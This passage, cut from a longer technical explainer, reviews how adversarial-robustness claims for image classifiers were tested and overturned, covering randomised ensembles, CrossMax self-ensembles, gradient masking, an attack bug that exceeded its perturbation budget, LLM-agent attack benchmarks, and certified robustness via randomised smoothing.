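Each member answers class A if its score is positive, and the ensemble picks between the two with a fair coin. The image is at x = 0 and belongs to class A, so both members classify it correctly. The attacker can move it by up to 2, which makes it easy to fool one member, since any point below −1 fools the first and any point above 1 fools the second.

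At x = 0, both members give the right class a probability of 0.73, and the slopes of their losses are −0.27 and +0.27. The average slope is exactly zero, so PGD started from the image never moves, and a tester would report 100% accuracy. But moving to x = 1.5 fools the second member and leaves the first one right, so the true expected accuracy is 50%. The attacker can't get it any lower, because the first member is wrong only below −1 and the second only above 1.

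A random start would make PGD work here, because away from zero the slopes no longer cancel and the attack moves outwards. It doesn't help in a second kind of case, which Dbouk and Shanbhag illustrate with a diagram. Suppose the image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, both zero, the members' scores are 0.8 − x₁ and 0.8 − x₂, and the attacker may move the image a Euclidean distance of 1. Changing either pixel by the full distance fools one member. But the average gradient points diagonally, so PGD ends up near (0.71, 0.71), where both scores are still positive, at about 0.09, and both members are right.

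The average loss at that useless point is 0.65, compared with 0.58 at (1, 0), where one member is wrong. Restarting the attack and keeping the result with the highest average loss would therefore keep the useless point. Averaging probabilities doesn't solve this case either, since the average probability of the right class is lower on the diagonal (0.52) than at (1, 0) (0.57).

The same happened with real networks. For a boosted pair of ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy under the averaged-loss attack rose from 61.10% when the attack started at the image itself to 62.80% with a random start and 62.95% with ten random restarts, so more searching made the attack slightly weaker.

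### Attacking the members one at a time

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, never averages gradients. It goes through the members in order, starting with the likeliest:

1. Estimate how far away the member's nearest decision boundary is, and in which direction, by treating the member as linear around the current image.
2. Mix that direction into the change found so far. If the boundary is within reach, give the direction just enough weight to carry the image across.
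3. Compute the ensemble's expected accuracy on the new image, and keep the change only if accuracy has not gone up.

For neural networks, ARC repeats this in many small steps. If the members are linear and all classify the original image correctly, ARC finds a change that lowers expected accuracy whenever one exists. It doesn't always find the change that lowers accuracy most, so even the accuracy measured under ARC is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack.

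The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255 for single adversarially trained networks and for boosted pairs that contain them.

| Network | Single network, PGD | Pair, averaged-loss PGD | Pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

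ResNet-20 appears to gain about 15 points, but under ARC it loses five. The same pattern held on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and for limits on Euclidean distance. The columns compare different attacks, which might be unfair to the pairs, but Dbouk and Shanbhag also ran ARC on a ResNet-20 pair while varying the probability of choosing each model. Accuracy was highest when the first model was always chosen, which is the same as using a single model.

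They also drew at random from three DVERGE networks. Each network kept about 87% accuracy on adversarial examples made for another member and almost none on examples made for itself. If the attacker could only target one member at a time, the ensemble would keep about 58% accuracy. Averaged-loss PGD reduced accuracy to 43.36% and ARC reduced it to 14.88%, so a single change to an input can often fool two or three of these networks together.

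### Random noise inside one network

A random self-ensemble gets its members from a single network by adding fresh noise in front of several layers, during both training and classification. To classify an image, it runs the image through the network several times and averages the predictions. Pinot and colleagues point out that a network with injected noise amounts to an infinite mixture of slightly different classifiers.

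Averaging removes most of the uncertainty that the game-theoretic argument relies on. With 100 independent passes, the random variation in the average is a tenth of the variation in one pass, so the attacker faces an almost fixed classifier. Any robustness has to come from the averaged function being smoother. (When the noise is in the input alone, this smoothness can support a proof, as a later section explains.)

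Attackers can counter the randomness with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over many draws of the noise. EOT works better on noisy copies of one network than on mixtures of different networks, because the copies return logits of similar size. The main risk is using too few draws, which biases the attack. In the 2018 audit, averaged gradients defeated stochastic activation pruning, a closely related defence that randomly drops activations inside the network.

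This kind of noise can also appear by accident. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) note in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* that a PyTorch model left in training mode keeps dropping units at random when it classifies. A tester who forgets to switch modes therefore evaluates a randomised ensemble without knowing it.

### How randomness misleads PGD and AutoAttack

Boytsov and colleagues tested standard attacks on an ensemble that draws one of three networks at random for each input. Plain PGD left only 2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the three were ordinarily trained ResNet-18 networks. The researchers had expected PGD to be less effective, because each gradient comes from whichever network is drawn. But the three networks shared an architecture, and PGD found changes that fooled all of them.

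They then combined three architectures, a ResNet-152, a wide ResNet and a vision transformer, and trained them adversarially at one of three perturbation budgets. All the attacks used a budget of 8/255.

| Training budget | Average of members, PGD | Ensemble, PGD | Ensemble, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 30% | 64% | 29% |
| 4/255 | 47% | 67% | 42% |
| 8/255 | 52% | 64% | 47% |

Under plain PGD, the ensemble of the weakest members looks as robust as the ensemble of the strongest. The two do not look equally robust under AutoAttack, whose gradient attacks average over 20 draws before each step. Each figure comes from 500 images and has a margin of error of up to about six points, but the gaps between PGD and AutoAttack are much larger. Diversity alone was therefore enough to defeat PGD without EOT, but not AutoAttack.

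To mislead AutoAttack, the members also had to mask their gradients. Boytsov and colleagues put a small denoising network in front of each classifier and trained only the denoiser, on adversarial examples, for at most one pass through the data at a very low learning rate. The denoiser masked the gradient remarkably well, even though it hardly changes the image, uses only differentiable operations, and includes a skip connection, which normally helps gradients flow. The researchers checked for numerical faults and found none.

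One such model was built on a classifier trained adversarially at 2/255. AutoAttack's gradient attacks left it with 92.4% accuracy, and Square Attack, which uses no gradient, reduced this to 41.0%. An attack computed on the classifier without its denoiser, then transferred to the full model, left 15.2% accuracy.

With a random draw among three such models, Square Attack hardly worked either. The suite left 90.8% and the transfer attack left 18.2%. The best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, had 71.1% at the time, so an ensemble with almost no robustness would have come first by nearly 20 points. (RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models.)

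Gradient attacks fail because of masking, while Square Attack, which relies on queries, fails because random selection makes it compare scores from different members. Random selection can defeat Square Attack even without masking. The attack reduced a single ordinary ResNet-18 to 1% accuracy, but accuracy stayed at 76% when one of three models was drawn at random for each input. PGD reduced the accuracy of that same random draw to 2%. AutoAttack warns users when a model's outputs are random, but the warning is easy to miss. The version it recommends for such models omits Square Attack, and Boytsov and colleagues had to add it back.

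### When mixing helps, and by how much

Mixing can still help, and with two members we can work out exactly when. Suppose the ensemble uses its main member with probability α, at least one half. Among the test images, let b be the share on which the attacker can fool the main member but not the second, c the share on which the attacker can fool the second but not the main one, and d the share on which the attacker can fool either, but never both with the same change. (An image that a member gets wrong without any attack counts as one on which the attacker can fool it.)

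On the b and d images, the main member alone would have no robust accuracy, and the mixture has 1 − α. On the c images, the main member alone would always be right, and the mixture loses 1 − α. On all other images, the two do equally well. The mixture's gain over its main member is therefore

$$(1-\alpha)\,(b + d - c)$$

Whether mixing helps doesn't depend on α. If the bracketed term is positive, equal weights are best, and if it is negative, it is best to use the main member alone. Against a perfect attacker, a weight of 0.8 or 0.9 is never the best choice, except in a tie. Such weights came out best in both evaluations with averaged gradients, which suggested that the attacks were too weak.

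The formula also shows that the claimed gains of boosted training were implausible. The second network never trains on attacks against itself, so it probably has almost no robustness. For the ResNet-20 pair, b is then about 0, c is about 45.66%, and d is at most the remaining 54.34%. With α at 0.9, the gain is less than one percentage point, whereas the averaged-loss attack suggested a gain of 15 points. If one change can usually fool both members whenever the main one is vulnerable, d is also near zero, and the pair's robust accuracy should be about 0.9 × 45.66%, or 41.1%. ARC measured 40.71%, and the same calculation is within two points of ARC's figure for the other four architectures.

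A randomised ensemble of any size is at least as robust as the average of its members, weighted by how often it uses each one, because finding one change that fools all the members is at least as hard as finding a separate change for each. The ensemble beats that average only on images where no single change fools every member that could be fooled separately. The DVERGE networks have almost no robustness individually, so most of the 14.88% accuracy that remained under ARC may be a real gain from combining them. That accuracy is still less than a third of what one adversarially trained network achieves.

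All of these figures are for an attacker who gets only one try. Against an ensemble with 50% expected accuracy, an attacker who submits the same altered image five times has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The defender could prevent this by choosing the member with a fixed rule based on the image, but an attacker who knows the rule could then predict the choice.

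## Ensemble everything everywhere: a defence and an attack that were both overstated

A single network can act as an ensemble, because each of its layers can make its own prediction. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combined such predictions with random noise and a new way of counting votes. It reported robust accuracy close to that of the best adversarially trained models, without using any adversarial training. Three months later, another group claimed to have reduced the accuracy almost to zero, but their attack had a bug. The corrected results lie between the two claims, much closer to the attackers'.

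### Many resolutions and many layers

The defence classifies a CIFAR image, 32 by 32 pixels, as follows:

1. Shrink the image to 16 by 16, 8 by 8 and 4 by 4 pixels, and enlarge each small version back to full size. With the original, this makes four copies.
2. Add random noise to each copy, shift it by up to three pixels, and slightly change its contrast and colour.
3. Stack the copies into one input with 12 colour channels instead of three, and run it through a network trained on such stacks.
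4. At several layers, compute a prediction with a small linear classifier. Each of these was trained on that layer's activations while the network itself stayed fixed.
5. Combine the predictions with a rule called CrossMax.

The first two steps imitate the human eye, which makes tiny involuntary movements and sees sharply only near the centre of its field of view.

Combining predictions from several layers should help if a change that fools the last layer leaves earlier ones correct. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested this on a ResNet-152. When they attacked its final output, the accuracy of most intermediate predictions hardly fell. Attacks on early, middle or late layers mainly affected layers at a similar depth. But these results, like those for DVERGE's members, show how attacks transfer, not what happens when the attacker targets all the predictions together.

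### CrossMax on a small table

If an ensemble averages logits, an attacker can push one predictor to an extreme score that outweighs all the others. Fort and Lakshminarayanan based their remedy on the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so a single extreme bid doesn't set the price.

Suppose five predictors look at an altered picture of a cat, and the attacker has pushed predictor E very hard towards "dog".

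| Predictor | Cat | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 22 | 1 |
| Average | 4.2 | 5.4 | 1.2 |

Averaging gives "dog", although four of the five predictors favour "cat". CrossMax first subtracts each row's highest value from that row, so that no predictor gains influence just because its numbers are large. It then subtracts each column's new highest value from that column, so that no class wins because of one outlier. Finally, it takes the third-highest value in each column.

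| Predictor | Cat | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| B | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| C | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −5 | −3 |
| E | −20 | 0 | −19 |
| Third highest | 0 | −3 | −2 |

"Cat" now wins, and making E's logit for "dog" even larger would not change that. (For ensembles of equally good networks, CrossMax uses the median instead, which with five predictors is the same thing.)

CrossMax also removes the logits of predictors A, D and E from the gradient. The combined score for "cat" is exactly zero as long as at least three predictors rank "cat" first, so small changes to the logits don't move it. The score for "dog" depends only on predictor B, and the score for "frog" only on B and C.

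One of the slopes even has the wrong sign for an attacker who wants "frog". If C's logit for "frog" rises, the column's highest value rises too, CrossMax subtracts more from B's entry, and the combined score for "frog" falls. An attacker following this slope would therefore lower C's logit for "frog". As the logits change, other predictors take over these roles and the slopes change abruptly.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan regarded this shifting as a strength, because the predictor that decides a class's score changes whenever the attacker tries to raise that score. But the shifting is a likely cause of gradient masking. The ensemble itself is not especially hard to fool in this example, because "dog" wins as soon as any three of the five predictors rank it first.

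### What the defence claimed

The table shows the reported accuracy at a budget of 8/255 for ResNet-152 networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned without adversarial examples. The last row gives the best adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 41.44% | 25.00% |
| With CrossMax over the layers | 53.12% | 46.29% |
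| Three such networks, combined by CrossMax | 71.88% | 48.16% |
| Best on the leaderboard | 73.71% | 42.67% |

A little one-step adversarial training raised the results for the three networks to 78.13% and 51.28%, which would have been records on both datasets.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the version of AutoAttack meant for models that make random choices, which omits the query attack that might have exposed masking. The CIFAR-10 results come from only 128 test images, so 71.88% has a margin of error of about eight points. The two best CIFAR-100 results come from 512 images.

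The same results also include lower figures. The best CIFAR-100 model still classified 37.32% of images correctly after the second of AutoAttack's two attacks, about 11 points below the headline figure. The headline figure seems to come from feeding the attacked images back into the network, which draws fresh noise each time, so an image it misclassified once may be classified correctly the next time.

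Fort and Lakshminarayanan argued against gradient masking by replacing the last step of CrossMax with a plain average. This lowered the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-100 network with some adversarial training from 57.81% to 39.06%. They reasoned that the loss would have been more serious if CrossMax had been accidentally masking gradients. But the noise and the two subtractions remained, and we might also see a 19-point loss if the last step had been hiding gradients. Changing the attack instead of the defence is more informative.

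### Gradients that people can read

The most striking argument for the defence was visual. Attacks on an ordinary network produce what looks like noise, but attacks on this one produced recognisable pictures. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to turn a pear into an apple, with changes limited to 128/255, the attack drew an edge that divided the pear into two apples. They could also generate recognisable pictures of CIFAR-100's classes starting from plain grey. An ordinary network and an adversarially trained one both classified an apple generated this way as an apple, while pictures generated from those two networks worked only on the network they came from.

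Based on such results, "Ensemble everything everywhere" proposes the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. Chan and colleagues' 2020 network was already a counterexample, because it had image-like gradients but almost no robustness.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own paper contains further evidence against the hypothesis, although they present it as a useful by-product. They attacked seven ordinary classifiers together. They built the change to the image as a sum of patterns at every resolution from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels, and applied random shifts and noise during the search. The attack produced clear pictures of the target classes, even though the classifiers had no defence.

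They also tested the method's components using OpenCLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, and asked for a photograph of the University of Cambridge. The attack produced only noise when it used a single full-resolution pattern. Adding random noise during the search gave a hint of structure, random shifts brought out the shapes of buildings, and the full set of resolutions made the picture clear. The network was the same throughout, so its robustness can't explain the improvement.

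The defence puts the same three ingredients into the classifier. When an attacker computes the classifier's input gradient, the chain rule adds up the contributions from the four copies, and the contribution from the 4 by 4 copy can only be a coarse pattern of large patches. Averaging over noise and shifts removes much of the fine detail. This architecture should therefore produce more readable gradients whether or not it is robust. The pear also changed by up to 16 times the usual budget, so it is weak evidence about whether an attack can succeed at 8/255.

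### Testing an attack by planting an answer

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, checked whether the original attacks could have found adversarial examples at all. They found that the defence's loss surface was spiky, which makes gradients a poor guide even over short distances. They also used a test that gives an attack a problem with a known solution.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, designed this test, which works on one image at a time:

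1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
2. Draw 999 random points inside the region of allowed changes and one point at a corner of it, where every pixel has moved by the full budget.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the original image and the 999 inner points in one class and the corner point in the other. If no such layer can be found, skip the image.
4. Move the decision boundary very close to the corner point, so that only a small region around it counts as the other class.
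5. Run the attack under test on the original image.

The corner point is an adversarial example by construction, so an attack that finds nothing has failed. The test also tries random changes, about as many as the attack has steps. If these succeed too, the problem was too easy and the result means little.

Zimmermann and colleagues' test requires an attack to find a planted adversarial example for 95% of images. They applied it to thirteen published defences whose evaluations turned out to be weak, and it flagged eleven. For one defence, the original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. After they fixed this and increased the PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test every time, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

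The pass rate for Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence was 60%, so on four images in ten the attack missed an adversarial example that existed within the budget. This result doesn't measure how many adversarial examples the real defence has, but it makes a reported accuracy of 62% or 72% very weak evidence of robustness.

Passing the test would not have settled the matter either, since a faulty evaluation of EMPIR, the mixed-precision ensemble, passed it. The attack in that evaluation tried to change whatever label the network predicted, even if that label was already wrong, so it sometimes corrected EMPIR's mistakes. The test can't reveal this error because the classifier in its constructed problem starts out right on every image. Conversely, four of the stronger attacks in Zimmermann and colleagues' study failed the test although they had badly damaged the defences, which suggests that still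 better attacks exist.

### From 62% to 11%

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues then improved the attack in stages. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the defence had 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. A first change to the attack reduced this to 54.0%. Accuracy fell to 32.6% when the attack averaged the predictions instead of using CrossMax, which the defence still used. Averaging gradients over the defence's random choices (EOT) reduced accuracy to 27.5%, and strengthening the attack once more reduced it to 11.3%. Their best combination of attacks left 10.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100.

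The small table shows why averaging helps the attacker so much. Under CrossMax, the attacker gets a slope from only two of the five predictors, and one of those slopes is misleading. Averaging uses the slopes of all five, so each step moves every predictor slightly towards the wrong class. The average is an imperfect objective, because some of the change goes to predictors whose votes the attacker doesn't need, but the attack still makes steady progress.

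Averaging misled attacks on the randomised ensembles of the previous section, so the same trick can rescue one attack and ruin another.

These figures come from 100 test images, so an accuracy near 11% has a margin of error of about six points, but a drop of 51 points is far too large to be chance. The attackers used the code that Fort had released, not the largest networks from the original paper, so nobody has shown that the three-network ensemble with 71.88% accuracy falls to 11%. It would very likely fall a long way, though, because it uses the same noise and the same rule for combining predictions.

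If the remaining 10.9% accuracy is real, it is more than an ordinary network would keep, but about a quarter of what Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network keeps under AutoAttack.

### The attack that left its budget

The first version of the re-evaluation, from November 2024, claimed that the defence's accuracy was much lower, at 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, explains what had gone wrong. The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds, each starting from the image that the last one had produced. PGD limits the change relative to a reference image, which should always be the original. The code used the start of the current round instead. Write x⁽⁰⁾ for the original image and x⁽ⁿ⁾ for the result of round n. Each round respected the budget,

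$$\|x^{(n)} - x^{(n-1)}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

but the total change could grow with every round:

$$\|x^{(n)} - x^{(0)}\|_\infty \le n\,\varepsilon$$

When Fort reran the code, the largest change to any pixel value was about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255. That is enough to turn every image into the same grey, so we can't judge the defence by its near-zero accuracy at that distance.

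Fort puts the size of the error at a factor of up to 20 and shows an example at 83/255, just over ten times the budget. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues put it at a factor of ten in their correction. Both can be right, since 20 is the most the bug allowed, and a pixel that moves up in one round and down in another stays below that limit.

Fort noticed the problem in December 2024, when his own version of the attack, which strictly tracked the size of the change, gave different results. He found the cause in the attackers' code. Jie Zhang, the first author, agreed with his diagnosis on 10 December, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, publicly acknowledged the mistake two days later. The corrected version followed in February 2025.

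Tramèr and his co-author Nicholas Carlini had helped to write the standard advice on testing defences, so knowing the field well is evidently not enough to prevent a mistake of this kind. A check inside the attack would also have missed the mistake if it had used the same wrong reference image, because every round stayed within 8/255 of its own starting point.

The correction recommends that an attack save its adversarial examples to a file and that a separate script verify them, which would have caught the error. The script loads the original test images and the saved ones, checks that no pixel value differs by more than 8/255 and that all values are still valid, and runs the unmodified defence on the saved images. It does not depend on how the attack works and shares no code with it. If the defence makes random choices, the script should classify each image several times and average the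 results. Publishing the file lets the defence's designers run the same check.

### Fort's reading of what remains

Fort argues that the defence keeps meaningful robustness when the attack stays within its limit. He attacked a stronger model than the released one, which used predictions from all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, and measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. That is higher than the 13.6% in the corrected re-evaluation, but less than half of the original 48% and lower than the roughly 27% that a much smaller network reaches on CIFAR-100 with ordinary PGD training. Fort designed the defence himself, and he doesn't say how many images he used.

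He also questions whether all the successful attacks should count as errors. In a lecture in November 2024, he showed an audience two altered images. The model's label had changed from "house" to "road" for one and from "sea" to "mountain" for the other. He gave the audience a short list of classes to choose from, and they mostly chose the model's new label. If a change of 8/255 can make people see a different object, a classifier that gives the new answer has arguably made no mistake.

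The point is fair for small, blurry pictures, but two images chosen for a lecture can't show how often this happens. It would close the gap between 13.6% and 48% only if people changed their minds about roughly a third of all test images. An experiment could measure this by showing people many altered images, mixed with unaltered ones and with successful attacks on other networks, without a list of suggested answers.

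### Bugs that favour the defence

The accumulating perturbations made an attack look too strong. Most known evaluation bugs make attacks look too weak, and some are just as small. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes one in the evaluation code for a defence accepted at a leading security conference. The code applied BPDA, the smooth stand-in for operations without a useful gradient, to a part that didn't need it. When Carlini removed it by editing one line, accuracy fell to 0%.

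The designers responded with new code that included a component missing from the paper. This time the evaluation needed BPDA but lacked it, and adding it, again in one line, broke the defence. A third version changed about 300 lines, and a one-line edit broke that too. Carlini complains that the defence had become a moving target, since the paper described none of these additions.

The paper's published results already contained evidence that its evaluation was flawed. It reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.5, where no classifier can do better than chance. It also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without one (83%). The designers explained that their defence removes noise from its inputs, but Carlini replied that an attack that leaves the image unchanged would then be stronger than the one they used. A paper from the same conference a year earlier had reported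 results for changes of up to 2.5 to pixel values that range from 0 to 1.

An evaluation needs two checks to catch both of these kinds of bug. A planted adversarial example can show that an attack is too weak, but an attack that exceeds its budget would pass that test easily. Measuring the saved images shows whether the attack exceeded its budget, though not whether it missed adversarial examples, and is the only one of the two checks simple enough to apply to every defence without adapting it.

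### Can a program do the testing?

Much of this work consists of reading other people's code and trying standard remedies, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 working implementations of defences from 46 papers, plus 24 short, clean implementations of known defences from a self-study course. An agent, a language model that can run programs and read the results, gets a defence's code and 1,000 images and has to return altered images within the budget. The benchmark then measures the defence's accuracy on those images, which keeps the scoring separate from the attack.

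An attack counts as successful if it reduces accuracy to less than half its original level. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 18 of the 24 course exercises but only 6 of the 51 real implementations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on more of the real implementations (11) but fewer of the exercises (13). Performance on the exercises was therefore a poor guide to performance on research code.

Of the 51 real defences in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 to run as a simple function from image to answer. It computed gradients for 22 of these, built a working one-step attack for 13, and built a working many-step attack for 11. Some failures had nothing to do with robustness. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, mostly because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Other failures were cases of gradient masking. When the gradient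 existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found a remedy. In one case, it had replaced an awkward operation with a made-up gradient that was the sum of the pixels.

A defence that survives such an agent may therefore be quite fragile. EMPIR kept 73.7% accuracy against the agents, although Tramèr and colleagues had broken it in 2020. Only one of the six agent set-ups produced a valid attack on Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence, which is also in the benchmark. That attack lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 83.7%, whereas people had reduced the released model's accuracy to about 11% the month before. The agents used language models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may do much better.

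## Randomised smoothing: averaging over noise with a proof

Nearly every robust accuracy in the earlier sections is an upper bound, which a better attack could lower. Randomised smoothing produces a lower bound. The method classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. It then uses the vote count to calculate a radius within which no change to the image can alter that answer. Random self-ensembles also average over noise, but their designers offered no proof. Other researchers had already proved weaker guarantees for smoothing. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the largest radius that the votes alone can justify.

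### From votes to a distance

The method starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier. To each pixel value it adds an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to choose for such a noisy copy:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \, \Pr\left( f(x+\eta) = c \right), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

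Let p_A be the probability of the winning class and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g gives the same answer for every change δ with

$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left( \Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B) \right)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. In practice, testers usually assume the worst about the remaining votes, namely that they all go to one rival. Then p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula shrinks to

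$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

With σ = 0.25 (on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1) and a p_A of at least 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. The noise is far larger, typically moving a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a distance of about 14.

### Why the guarantee holds

When the attacker moves the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. We know that f classifies 99% of the original cloud as A, but not where the other 1% lies. The proof assumes this 1% lies wherever it would help the attacker most.

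Moving the cloud makes some points more likely and others less. The likelihood of a point z changes by the factor

$$\exp\left( \frac{\delta^\top (z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2} \right)$$

This factor depends only on how far z lies from the image in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance. In the worst case, then, all of f's errors lie as far as possible in that direction, behind a flat boundary. That boundary has to cut off 1% of the original cloud, so it stands 2.33 standard deviations from the image, which is the same 0.58 as before. Moving the cloud towards the boundary leaves class A with a share of

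$$\Phi\left( \Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma} \right)$$

In the example, the winning class's share of the votes falls from 99% to 91% after a move of 0.25, to 63% after 0.5 and to 50% after 0.58. For any other base classifier that starts with the same 99%, the share stays at least this high at every distance, so no attack that moves the input by less than 0.58 can change the winner.

The argument never uses a gradient. It holds for a base classifier that rounds its inputs, saturates its probabilities or makes random choices, because it needs only the vote shares. A rounding step in front of the network would stop PGD completely, but it would change the certified radius only if it changed how the network votes. Gradient masking therefore cannot inflate a certificate. (The theorem is also a kind of Lipschitz limit, since Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share can't change faster than 1/σ per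 unit of distance, and it places no restriction on the network's layers.)

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote shares alone cannot certify a larger radius, because some base classifier with the same shares would make the smoothed prediction change just beyond it. For a particular network, however, the true safe distance can be much larger. In a one-dimensional example of the kind they give, σ is 1 and the base classifier outputs B within 0.61 of zero and A everywhere else. At zero, A gets 54% of the votes and a certified radius of only 0.1. Moving the input in either direction puts fewer noisy samples in B's interval, so A wins everywhere.

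### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From that count, compute a lower bound on p_A that is correct with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

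A lower bound of 0.99 takes about 99,100 votes out of 100,000.

Even unanimous votes give a limited radius. If the true probability is p, then n copies all vote for the candidate with probability pⁿ. The lower bound is the value of p at which this equals 0.001:

$$p = 0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993, \qquad \Phi^{-1}(0.99993) \approx 3.8$$

With 100,000 votes, smoothing can never certify a distance of more than about 3.8σ, even if the base classifier makes no mistakes. A million votes would raise the cap only to about 4.35σ. This cap is why certified accuracy drops suddenly to zero at some distance for each noise level. A summary table in the original paper lists 19% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a distance of 2 for σ = 0.5, which is an error because the cap for that noise level is 1.9. The full results list the 19% under σ = 1.

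The guarantee is statistical, since each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. In a test set of 10,000 images, up to ten certificates could be false on average. Cohen and colleagues worked out a correction for an entire test set and found that certified accuracy barely changed.

Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes far fewer votes. The system abstains when the leading class isn't clearly ahead. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Accuracy was 65%, 68% and 69%, so most of the abstentions with 100 votes were on images the smoothed classifier would have got wrong.

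However, an attacker can often make the system abstain inside the certified radius, even though they can't force a wrong answer there (beyond the small chance of failure). The right class stays ahead, but its lead can become too small to detect reliably. In the running example, a change of length 0.57 can reduce its share to about 52%, and a hundred votes are too few to reliably distinguish 52% from 48%.

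### How large the certified changes are

The certificate covers changes up to a certain Euclidean length, while most of the earlier sections limited the change to each pixel value. As with Lipschitz certificates, the equivalent per-pixel limit is much smaller. It is the radius divided by the square root of the number of values, and that square root is 55.4 for CIFAR-10. A radius of 0.58 therefore covers changes of up to 0.0105 to every value, or 2.7/255, which is about a third of the usual limit.

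Covering the full 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74. This is impossible with σ = 0.25, which caps the radius at 0.95. With σ = 0.5, the base classifier would need to classify 99.975% of the noisy copies correctly. With σ = 1 it would need only 96%, but the images are much harder to recognise at that noise level.

The conversion is wasteful, since a radius of 1.74 also covers large changes to a few pixels that the per-pixel limit forbids. A better analysis of the same votes can't avoid this. The tightness result shows that the changes that can be proved harmless from those votes form exactly a ball in Euclidean distance, and the cube of per-pixel changes has to fit inside it.

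The converted figures are even smaller for ImageNet. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a radius of 0.5 covers a change to each value of only a third of one step out of 255. Larger images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. Cohen and colleagues prove that doubling an image's width and height lets the defender double σ, and therefore the radius. But the square root of the number of values also doubles, so the per-pixel limit doesn't change.

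Other noise distributions suit other distances. Laplace noise, for example, can give a guarantee against attacks that keep the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels below a limit. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, points out that all of these guarantees cover what an attacker adds to the pixel values. A slight rotation can move a picture a long way in Euclidean distance, and the certificate then offers no protection.

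### Training the base classifier on noise

The theorem applies to any base classifier, but an ordinary network makes a poor one because it has never seen heavily noisy pictures and often misclassifies them. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) identifies this as the reason smoothed classifiers tend to perform badly without special training. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives figures for older methods. With Laplace noise and a limit of 0.5 on the sum of absolute changes, smoothing certified 12.8% of CIFAR-10 images when the network had ordinary training, hardly better than chance, and 60.4% when it had trained on noisy images.

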